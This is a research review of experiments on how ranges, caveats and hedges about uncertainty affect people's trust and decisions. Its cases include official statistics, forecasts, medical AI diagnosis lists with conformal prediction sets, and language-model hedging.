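| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or as a vague statement, but only the vague statement significantly reduced trust. In pooled data from all four experiments, with 4,249 participants, the range also lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague statement. Trust in the source fell by a negligible 0.03 with the range and by 0.21 with the vague statement.

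The effect on trust depended on the format. In the third experiment, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in the figure. Adding "±99,000", which means the same thing, lowered trust by about half a point, and so did giving the range without the 116,000. The plus-or-minus format caused no significant loss of trust in the next experiment, on migration, so it may not lower trust in general. Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also didn't make the figure seem less certain.

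The migration experiment also tested whether people use uncertainty as an excuse to reject figures they dislike. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less in every format, but the range did not affect them differently from others.

For the field test, the BBC showed readers of its news website different versions of a real article about unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a survey, those who saw the range found the figure less certain than those who didn't, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. However, the respondents already had a high opinion of the statisticians, and none of the versions included the vague statement that had lowered trust in the online experiments.

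Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and others saw the vague statement. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague statement by 0.26. The vague statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. The results varied little between countries, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea than elsewhere.

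A follow-up with 2,309 people in the UK compared estimates of current daily deaths with predictions for the coming week. For both, the range had no significant effect on trust in the number, but the vague statement lowered it. Neither affected trust in the source.

These experiments show that a range reduces trust only a little, but they don't show that numbers are better than words. The vague statement differed from the range in content as well as format, because it left people to imagine how far off the figure might be. A sentence such as "the true figure could be up to 5% higher or lower" might work as well as a range.

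Some loss of trust in a figure is also appropriate. Someone who thought that statisticians had counted every unemployed person should rely on the unemployment figure less after learning that it is an estimate. It would be more serious if people lost trust in the statisticians for telling them this, because statisticians would then have a reason to keep quiet about uncertainty.

More worryingly, people barely noticed how wide the range was. In the second of the 2020 experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and people found the figure about equally uncertain each time. They had no way to tell whether 71,000 people either way was a lot, and they had no decision to make that depended on it.

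### When the evidence itself is weak

Comments on the quality of the evidence can also reduce trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with a total of 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read an estimate of how many people with a positive COVID-19 test would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence behind the estimate was high, low or uncertain.

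People told that the quality was low or uncertain trusted the estimate less and used it less in their decisions. Those told it was high responded much like those told nothing about quality. Giving a reason, such as disagreement among experts or a lack of data, made no difference.

Readers therefore seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone says otherwise. Failing to mention that evidence is weak misleads them, but a source that mentions it is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Rating every claim, as Cochrane's reviewers do, would at least keep readers from taking a missing rating as a good sign.

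### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

A range may surprise readers of official statistics, because the statistics look like facts. People respond differently to ranges for events that everyone knows are uncertain, such as football matches. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people used advice to forecast uncertain events. Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

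Ratings don't show whether people follow the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned more money for more accurate predictions. Most of the studies were about sports. In one, participants first predicted how many points two American football teams would score in total. They then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as 45 points. Half were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

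In this study, the largest of the 12, people chose the model's prediction 33.1% of the time when it came with a range and 30.4% when it didn't. Ranges made people more likely to follow predictions in 11 of the 12 studies, and the effect was statistically significant in seven. The size of the effect did not depend on how wide the range was. When people predicted the answers to a survey, they followed an adviser who gave no range in 34.8% of their choices, one who gave a 75% range in 40.6%, and one who gave a 95% range in 40.8%.

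Following the model usually led to better decisions, because it was more accurate than the participants. But ranges were just as persuasive when the advice was worthless. In one baseball study, the adviser's predictions were random numbers, and people's own guesses were better. Adding a range still raised the share of choices that followed the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. A range can therefore improve decisions by making people more likely to follow good advice, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

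### Unknown odds

Both Kerr and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues link their results to ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg demonstrated. A statement that a figure "could be higher or lower" is more ambiguous than a range, so people would plausibly like it less. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and most research on ambiguity aversion concerns gambles on future events, not published statistics.

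For a single choice, ambiguity aversion can be expensive. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn pays $100 if it is red. One urn has 30 red balls in 100. Another has either 20 or 40, with equal probability. The chance of winning is 30% with either urn, since

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

Someone who pays $5 to swap the second urn for the first is $5 poorer and no likelier to win.

The preference makes more sense when someone relies on the same unknown probability many times. Over 100 draws from the same urn, replacing the ball each time, both urns give 30 wins on average. But the standard deviation is about 5 wins with the first urn and 11 with the second, because if the second urn has only 20 red balls, the odds are worse on every draw. Similarly, a fruit grower who relies on one doubtful estimate of the frost risk all season may reasonably pay to avoid ruinous total losses. Caution is also sensible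 if whoever filled the urn or made the forecast would gain if the reader lost.

Some readers act on the worst figure in the range. Suppose a stallholder has $500 of stock that rain would ruin and can rent cover for $175, so renting is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 35%. The forecast gives a 20 to 40% chance. If the best estimate is 30%, going without cover loses $150 on average. A stallholder who treats the chance as 40% will rent cover, which costs $25 more on average.

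### Blankets for alpacas

In 2019, van der Bles and colleagues found no systematic research on how expressing uncertainty about present facts affects people's decisions. More researchers have studied decisions based on forecasts. In both experiments in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Lace Padilla and colleagues gave participants a forecast's spread and told them how confident the forecasters were.

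Participants managed a Red Cross budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and sending none cost $6,000 if the temperature fell below freezing (32°F). The costs were the same as in the first road-salting game, so the threshold was again about 17%. The forecast was a quantile dotplot, a pile of dots along a temperature scale. In the first experiment it had 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, so three dots below freezing meant a 15% chance of a freeze.

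The expected temperature alone isn't enough to make this decision. The table shows three forecasts with the same expected low of 34°F but different standard deviations, assuming a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation | 80% range | Chance of freezing | Expected loss without blankets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°F | 32.7 to 35.3°F | 2% | $137 | No blankets |
| 2°F | 31.4 to 36.6°F | 16% | $952 | No blankets |
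| 3°F | 30.2 to 37.8°F | 25% | $1,515 | Blankets |

The wider the spread, the warmer the forecast has to be before it is safe to send no blankets. The best switching point is 33.0°F with the narrowest spread, 33.9°F with the middle one and 34.9°F with the widest.

The first experiment, with 90 online workers, used only the middle spread. Participants first made 12 decisions from the plots alone, and on average stopped sending blankets at too low a temperature. They then made 36 decisions with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in the forecast. Participants became more cautious as the forecasters' confidence fell, and when it was low, they sent blankets on nights when the plot alone didn't justify the cost. About half of the participants changed the temperature at which they stopped sending blankets by no more than 1°F, while 17 changed it by more than 2°F.

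In the second experiment, another 90 people saw all three spreads. Their switching points rose with the spread, as they should have. The forecasters' confidence also mattered, but less than in the first experiment. With the widest spread and no remark about confidence, people again took too many risks.

People can therefore use the width of a distribution when a decision depends on it, even though readers of the unemployment figures barely noticed the width. A dotplot also lets readers work out the relevant chance by counting dots, whereas a range gives only two points. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which people made better decisions under risk with dotplots than with intervals or written descriptions.

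The effect of the confidence remarks is harder to interpret. Participants always decided first without the remarks, so some of the added caution may have come from practice. It is also unclear how cautious they should have been. If forecasters lack data, the real spread is probably wider than the plot shows, and the best switching point is higher. But participants had to guess how much wider from the words "low confidence", and calling their choices too cautious assumes the plot was right.

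People trusted forecasts less when the forecasters said they had low confidence, but trusted wide forecasts about as much as narrow ones. This seems sensible, since a well-calibrated forecast can be wide.

### When a range changes the choice

A range of possible values helps whenever a reader cares about a particular level, such as freezing, and hasn't been told the probability of crossing it. A forecaster who knows that everyone cares about the same level can give that probability instead. Readers who care about different levels, such as farmers whose crops tolerate different amounts of cold, need the range or the whole distribution.

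Bounds on a probability, by contrast, add nothing to a correct average for someone who has to choose now, makes the choice once and minds only the expected loss, because that loss depends only on the average probability. Take the original stallholder, who can rent cover for $100 to protect $500 of stock, and so should rent it when the chance of rain is above 20%. If the chance of rain is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, the average is 25%, and the expected loss in the open is $125. The stallholder should rent cover, as they would if the forecaster had said 25%.

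It becomes useful if the stallholder can wait. Suppose a later forecast will reveal whether the chance is 10% or 40%. At 10% they would stay in the open, with an expected loss of $50, and at 40% they would rent cover for $100. The average cost is

0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $100 = $75

Waiting therefore saves $25 compared with renting cover now, and is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. If the possible figures were 25% and 35% instead, the stallholder would rent cover either way, and waiting would save nothing. More evidence is valuable only if it could move the probability across the threshold, so the stallholder learns more from a range than from its average when the threshold lies inside the range.

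People don't always apply this test. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir that van der Bles and colleagues describe, students considered booking a holiday. Those who imagined that they didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew the result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Paying to wait makes sense for a student who would book only after passing, but not for one who would book either way, to celebrate or to recover, because the result wouldn't change that student's decision.

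A range can mislead if it replaces the best estimate. The COVID-19 text gave 17% as the share of older patients who needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. If a hospital planner's decision depended on whether the share exceeded 20%, using the range's midpoint of 22% instead of the best estimate would reverse the decision. Giving both the estimate and the bounds avoids this, and in the experiments that format reduced trust little or not at all.

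Telling readers that the evidence behind a forecast is weak can change even a single choice, because it gives them a reason to rely less on the forecast and more on what they already knew. Suppose it rains on 10% of ordinary Saturdays and a forecaster with poor data says 30%. A stallholder who gives the two figures equal weight arrives at 20%, exactly the threshold, so trusting the data slightly more or less would determine the choice. The forecaster can judge better than the stallholder how much weight the data deserve, and can publish a figure that already allows for their weakness. The forecaster should then say so, or the stallholder may adjust for it again.

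## When does a ranked list of alternatives help more than one answer with a probability?

Possible diagnoses don't lie along a scale the way possible temperatures do, so a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can't give a range, as a forecaster can for tonight's low, and has to name the other possibilities. Designers of AI systems for diagnosis can likewise list the possible answers, or they can show one answer with a probability.

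Suppose a patient has sharp chest pain, and an AI system puts the probability of a strained muscle at 46%, acid reflux at 30%, a blood clot in the lung at 16%, pneumonia at 5% and shingles at 3%. Suppose also that these invented figures are calibrated and that exactly one of the five diagnoses is right.

### What each format tells the doctor

A doctor who reads "Strained muscle, 46%" learns that the top diagnosis is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but not what else the patient might have. The other 54% could be mostly acid reflux, or could include a large chance of a clot. If an examination rules out a strained muscle, the system's answer doesn't help the doctor decide what to consider next.

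A ranked list without probabilities doesn't show how much more likely one alternative is than another. A doctor might see five possible diagnoses, with a strained muscle ranked first and a blood clot third. The order could be the same whether the strained muscle had a probability of 90% or all five diagnoses were close to 20%. The clot could have any probability from almost 0% to 33%, so its rank alone isn't enough to decide whether to order a scan.

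With both the order and the numbers, the doctor can see that the first two diagnoses account for 76% of the probability and the first three for 92%. If an examination rules out a strained muscle, dividing the remaining figures by 0.54 gives 56% for reflux and 30% for a clot. The doctor can also add evidence that the system lacked. Suppose the patient has a swollen leg, which is four times as common with a clot as with any of the other diagnoses. The probability of a clot is then

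(4 × 0.16) / (4 × 0.16 + 0.84) ≈ 0.43

A ranked list of diagnoses is more useful than the top diagnosis alone only if the alternatives could lead to different tests or treatments. If all five diagnoses on a list called for the same painkiller, the doctor would do just as well with only the first.

### Likeliest first or most dangerous first?

A doctor should sometimes act on a less likely diagnosis before a more likely one. The table gives each diagnosis an invented score for the harm of ignoring it if it is correct. Multiplying this score by the diagnosis's probability gives the expected harm of ignoring it.

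| Diagnosis | Probability | Harm if ignored | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | 46% | 1 | 0.46 |
| Acid reflux | 30% | 2 | 0.60 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16% | 100 | 16.00 |
| Pneumonia | 5% | 40 | 2.00 |
| Shingles | 3% | 10 | 0.30 |

When the list is ranked by stakes, the clot moves from third to first and pneumonia from fourth to second. A scan that would prevent the harm from a clot is worth doing if its cost, risk and inconvenience total less than 16 on the same scale. The doctor can therefore order the scan while still believing that the patient has probably strained a muscle.

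Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give a similar example of a doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin. Psoriasis may be more likely than melanoma, but the doctor may do better to follow up on the possible melanoma because a delay could be so harmful. They also point out that counting correct diagnoses is a poor way to judge such decisions because it treats every error as equally bad. Most experiments on lists count correct answers, so they provide little evidence on whether lists help people act on dangerous possibilities.

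If the list is sorted by stakes, readers may assume that the first item is the most likely. Sorting this way also requires someone to assign a number to each harm, and patients may disagree with that number. A designer could avoid both problems by sorting by probability and marking the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

### How conformal prediction chooses the length of a list

A designer also has to decide how long the list should be. It can always show a fixed number of answers, such as the top three. Alternatively, the designer can use conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005. It produces a prediction set, a list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Its simplest form has three steps.

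1. **Score past cases.** Take 99 patients whose true diagnoses are known and whose records played no part in training the system. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the system considered the truth unlikely.
2. **Choose a cut-off.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% list, the cut-off is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.88.
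3. **List every answer that passes.** For the new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each diagnosis, and list those at or below 0.88. In other words, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

The patient with chest pain gets a list of three diagnoses: strained muscle, reflux and clot. For a 95% list, the cut-off would be the 95th score. If that were 0.96, the list would include any diagnosis with a probability of at least 4%, which would add pneumonia. A patient with a 97% probability of a strained muscle would get a list of one with either cut-off. The length of the list therefore shows roughly how uncertain the system is.

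With n past cases and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past patients, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although bad probabilities tend to make the lists longer.

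### What the coverage guarantee promises

Coverage is the share of lists that contain the right answer. The guarantee is that coverage will average at least 90% over many patients and many possible samples of past cases. This doesn't mean that a particular patient's list has a 90% chance of including the true diagnosis. Suppose the lists include it for 78 of 80 straightforward patients and 12 of 20 difficult ones. Coverage is then 90% overall but only 60% for the difficult patients, who most need a good list.

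*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that a standard conformal method met its overall coverage target on a set of medical images but fell short on the most uncertain ones. The method listed two or more labels for only 10 of 17,778 images. Researchers can set separate targets for groups of patients, but this takes more data. Hullman and colleagues explain that nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual without making assumptions about the data, yet they note that some applied papers describe these prediction sets as "personalized".

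The guarantee also depends on the new patients resembling the old ones. A cut-off set at one hospital may give lower coverage than expected at another hospital with a different mix of diseases.

A basic prediction set also doesn't show which item is most likely. The list of strained muscle, reflux and clot would be the same if their probabilities were 74%, 13% and 13%. Readers who treat the three as equally likely will overestimate the chance of a clot in both cases. Readers who always prepare for the worst item on the list will order the scan, and Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that prediction sets are ideal for people this cautious. Calibrated probabilities are better for someone who wants to minimize the average loss and has no information that the system lacks, because they provide everything that person needs from the system to decide. A set is most useful when the probabilities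 are too unreliable to report.

### Do people choose better from a list?

The first research on giving these sets to people used image classifiers that are now several years old. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed that an AI system should show experts a set and require them to choose from it, so that they would no longer have to judge when to trust the system. The team tested the idea on simulated experts.

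*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested prediction sets with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers as they sorted images into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. Some could choose only from the classifier's prediction set, while others could also choose "Other" and pick any category. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. People who had to stay within the set were more accurate than those who could leave it, across the whole range of useful cut-offs for including a category. When the set contained the right answer, people also did better with shorter sets, unless the image was very easy.

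People did better when they had to choose from the set, even though anyone given a set without the right answer is bound to be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) partly explains why. When people were free to leave the set, they found the right answer outside it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was inside. Few hospitals would impose such a rule on doctors, because a rule that raises average accuracy can still force an error on someone who would have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this harm.

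Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether a list should vary in length. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, a third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set, which varies in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

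People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-item lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-item lists. With a cruder method that lengthened the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer, so part of their advantage came from not listing alternatives when the model was sure.

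The experiment did not test ranking, because participants weren't shown the model's ranking of the answers or their probabilities. This may have made them less accurate. On the emotion task, they would have done better by always choosing the model's top answer, which was right 67.2% of the time, but they couldn't tell which answer that was. The model was also more accurate than people with lists on the Wikipedia task, but not on the photographs.

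*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared lists with a single answer. Each of 600 people labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels and earning 25 cents for each correct answer. People with no help were right 41% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw the model's top answer with a confidence score, 64% for those who saw its top ten answers with scores, and 66% for those who saw a conformal set sorted by confidence but without scores.

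The results behind these averages varied widely between images. The researchers had degraded three-quarters of the images each person saw, for example by blurring them. "Easy" and "hard" in the table describe how well the model did on the image.

| Images | Average length of set | One answer and score | Ten answers and scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
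| Clear, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy images, the model's top answer was always right, so the alternatives could only distract people. On the hard ones, it was usually wrong, while the conformal sets contained the right label for 90% of the images. Lists helped where the top answer was often wrong but the right one was still on the list. Even then, a very long list could be useless. In the last row of the table, people who had to search through some 90 labels did about as well as people without any help, who were right 52.2% of the time.

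Many people overlooked the right label even though it was on the list. When they mislabeled clear images, the list had included the right label about 60% of the time with conformal sets and 80% of the time with ten answers. People offered to pay similar amounts for each display, between $1.70 and $1.84, which was about twice what the displays had added to their earnings.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing alternatives, because the conformal sets had no scores and the other displays did. On degraded images the scores were unreliable and may have misled people. The sets' high coverage was also partly luck, since degrading the images violates the assumption behind the coverage guarantee.

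### Doctors with lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors already use a list called a differential diagnosis, which contains the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and they narrow it down with questions and tests. An AI system can add to this list, but its suggestions may be wrong.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) describes an early trial in which 22 doctors read 16 written cases and gave up to three diagnoses for each. Half of the doctors also saw a list of ten diagnoses suggested by an AI system. By design, the list contained the right diagnosis in half of the cases. The doctors' answers included the right diagnosis 57.4% of the time with the list and 56.3% without it.

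When the right diagnosis was on the list, doctors who saw the list found it 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who didn't. When the right diagnosis was missing, doctors who saw the list did worse, finding it 30.7% of the time compared with 38.6%. The trial was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. If the true effects were a gain of 11.4 points and a loss of 7.9, a list would improve overall accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis more than about 41% of the time.

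AI systems built on large language models then produced much better lists. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested a Google system called AMIE on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, two of 20 clinicians first listed up to ten diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists using internet search and other references, and one of them could also use AMIE.

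| Who made the list | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 34% | 16% |
| Clinicians with search | 44% | 24% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 52% | 25% |
| AMIE alone | 59% | 29% |

AMIE helped clinicians list the right diagnosis more often than search did, but hardly changed how often they put it first. Clinicians using AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 for those using search. The lists made with AMIE were also slightly longer (an average of 7.6 diagnoses, compared with 6.9), which would by itself raise the chance of including the right one. Clinicians could also ask AMIE follow-up questions, so its list may not explain all of the improvement.

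A list can be more useful than a top answer. In AMIE's own figures, the right diagnosis was among its ten suggestions twice as often as it was first. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, describes a similar pattern with the newer model GPT-5.1, which tended to list the right diagnosis but not put it first.

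*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) tested an AI system whose list of possible diagnoses changes while the doctor talks to the patient. In the trial, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Their final answers, of up to three diagnoses, included the right one 74.6% of the time with the system and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was right 57.0% of the time with the system and 47.8% without it, but this difference could have been due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the system.

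The trial probably overstates the benefit in ordinary practice. Doctors in the comparison group couldn't look anything up, and in McDuff's study search alone produced more than half the improvement that AMIE did. The research team also included staff of the company that makes the system.

### Anchoring

Doctors may give too much weight to the first diagnosis they see or think of, an error called anchoring. In the AMIE study, clinicians tended to stick to the diagnoses they had written down before getting help, which may partly explain why their final lists were worse than AMIE's own. McDuff and colleagues suggest that asking clinicians for an unaided list first may have strengthened this tendency.

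Doctors who see the AI system's list first may anchor on its top item. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyzes a mathematical model of a person choosing from an algorithm's ordered shortlist. In this model, a person who adopts the algorithm's order adds nothing to it, but the two together can do better than either alone if the order has little influence on the person or the shortlist is short.

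Evidence from doctors on this kind of anchoring is still weak. In the 2026 consultations, when the system's leading suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time among doctors who could see it and 38.8% among those who couldn't. A 17-point gap would be serious if real, but it was not statistically significant.

### When the right answer is missing

A doctor may assume that a list covers every possibility, which is dangerous when the right diagnosis isn't on it. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of AI models that classify cancers, found that when the top answer was wrong, the model's list of possible answers, called a conformal set, still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the list showed that the tumour's subtype was uncertain, which was a reason to order another test before choosing a treatment. But in the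 other fifth of these cases, a doctor who considered only the listed answers would have missed the right one.

Showing fewer predictions can have a similar effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed patients for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. Withholding the AI system's wrong predictions reduced the harm from overreliance, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which a system in a real hospital couldn't do.

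A simple precaution is to end the list with the probability that none of its items is right. For the patient with chest pain, the 90% list would then end with "something else, 8%". The doctor would learn more from this than from a list that stops after the clot, but still wouldn't know that most of the 8% is pneumonia, the second most important diagnosis by expected harm.

A list can also take into account the consequences of a wrong answer. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) tests this on the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease and related disorders. One version of its method adds a disease to every list that would otherwise contain only "healthy", so that no list rules out illness. The drawback is that healthy people also get longer and more worrying lists.

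*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tries to certify that the rate of severe errors stays below a chosen limit. It succeeded for two of three sets of medical images with a limit of 5%, but for none with a limit of 1%, because there were too few severe cases to support the claim even if the system had made no errors. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, you need about 300 severe cases without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and more if you test several claims at once. Hospitals may take years to collect that many cases of a rare disease.

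## How do people act when an AI system hedges in words?

Chatbots rarely list alternatives or give probabilities. If they express doubt at all, they usually hedge, which means weakening a claim without giving a number, as in "I'm not sure, but". Hedges are at least as vague as words like "likely", which readers interpret in very different ways. But a reader who only has to decide whether to use an answer or check it may not need an exact probability, as long as the hedges appear on the answers worth checking.

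### What makes a hedge informative

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about visa rules and gets 90 of them right. Checking an answer takes 10 minutes and always reveals whether it is right, while acting on a wrong answer wastes 50 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 10/50, or 20%.

The table compares three ways the assistant could hedge. The last column shows the total time lost by a traveller who checks every hedged answer and no others.

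| Answers the assistant hedges | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of the 10 wrong ones, 9 of the 90 right ones | 40% | 5% | 350 |
| 5 of the 10 wrong ones, 45 of the 90 right ones | 10% | 10% | 750 |
| All 100 | 10% | (no unhedged answers) | 1,000 |

A traveller who never checked anything would lose 500 minutes. Acting on the hedges saves time only in the first row, where hedges are much more common on wrong answers than on right ones. In the other two rows, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other answer, so the traveller would do better to ignore the hedging.

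### Do models hedge on the answers they get wrong?

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) examined the hedges of GPT-5 and other models in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They asked the models factual questions from three test sets, then used a small model trained on people's ratings of similar phrases to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if the wording carried no information about whether an answer was right.

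For GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, the results were 54% and 57% on two of the test sets and 76% on the third and hardest, where the model answered only about 20% of the questions correctly. Refusals to answer counted as zero confidence, which may have raised that third result. When the researchers told the model to hedge if it was unsure, the three results rose to 60%, 67% and 81%. The largest Qwen3 model also improved, from 51–57% to 62–71%. A simple instruction can make hedges more informative, but few users will think to give it.

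*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's hedges with its own confidence, measured by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often its answers agree. It scores the match from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means hedges and confidence are unrelated. Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 by default, and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

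The researchers then trained the models on their own answers, rewritten with hedges that matched their confidence. The better of two versions of this training raised scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell slightly, by at most 3.6 percentage points for the largest model. But this training only teaches a model to report how consistent it is, so one that makes the same mistake every time will still sound certain. It can also produce odd sentences. When asked who directed a film, one of the trained models named someone and said it was "unlikely" that this person had directed it, which steers the reader away from that answer without offering another.

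The problem persists in more recent open models. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the models computed internally for each option were better calibrated than their hedges, so the wording conveyed the models' reliability less accurately than it could have. Averaged over all the methods tested, calibration was best in English, although its lead over French was not significant.

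### Hedges placed at random

The best-known experiment on how people respond to hedges used deliberately uninformative ones. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

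One of these groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers. One of those two saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The table shows how often people gave the right answer. The figures are statistical estimates, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
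|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points compared with no hedges, a significant improvement. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and not significant. Both groups improved mainly because they followed the AI less often when it was wrong.

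The hedges seem to have produced these gains by making people more cautious in general, even about answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. People could not have used the hedges to tell good answers from bad ones, because a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

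General caution was useful because the system was wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, it could do harm. In the impersonal group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points. If people reacted in the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, a randomly placed hedge would lower their accuracy by

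0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2 ≈ 9 points

The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about 2.5 points. People would probably react differently to a system they knew to be good, so these figures are only a rough guide.

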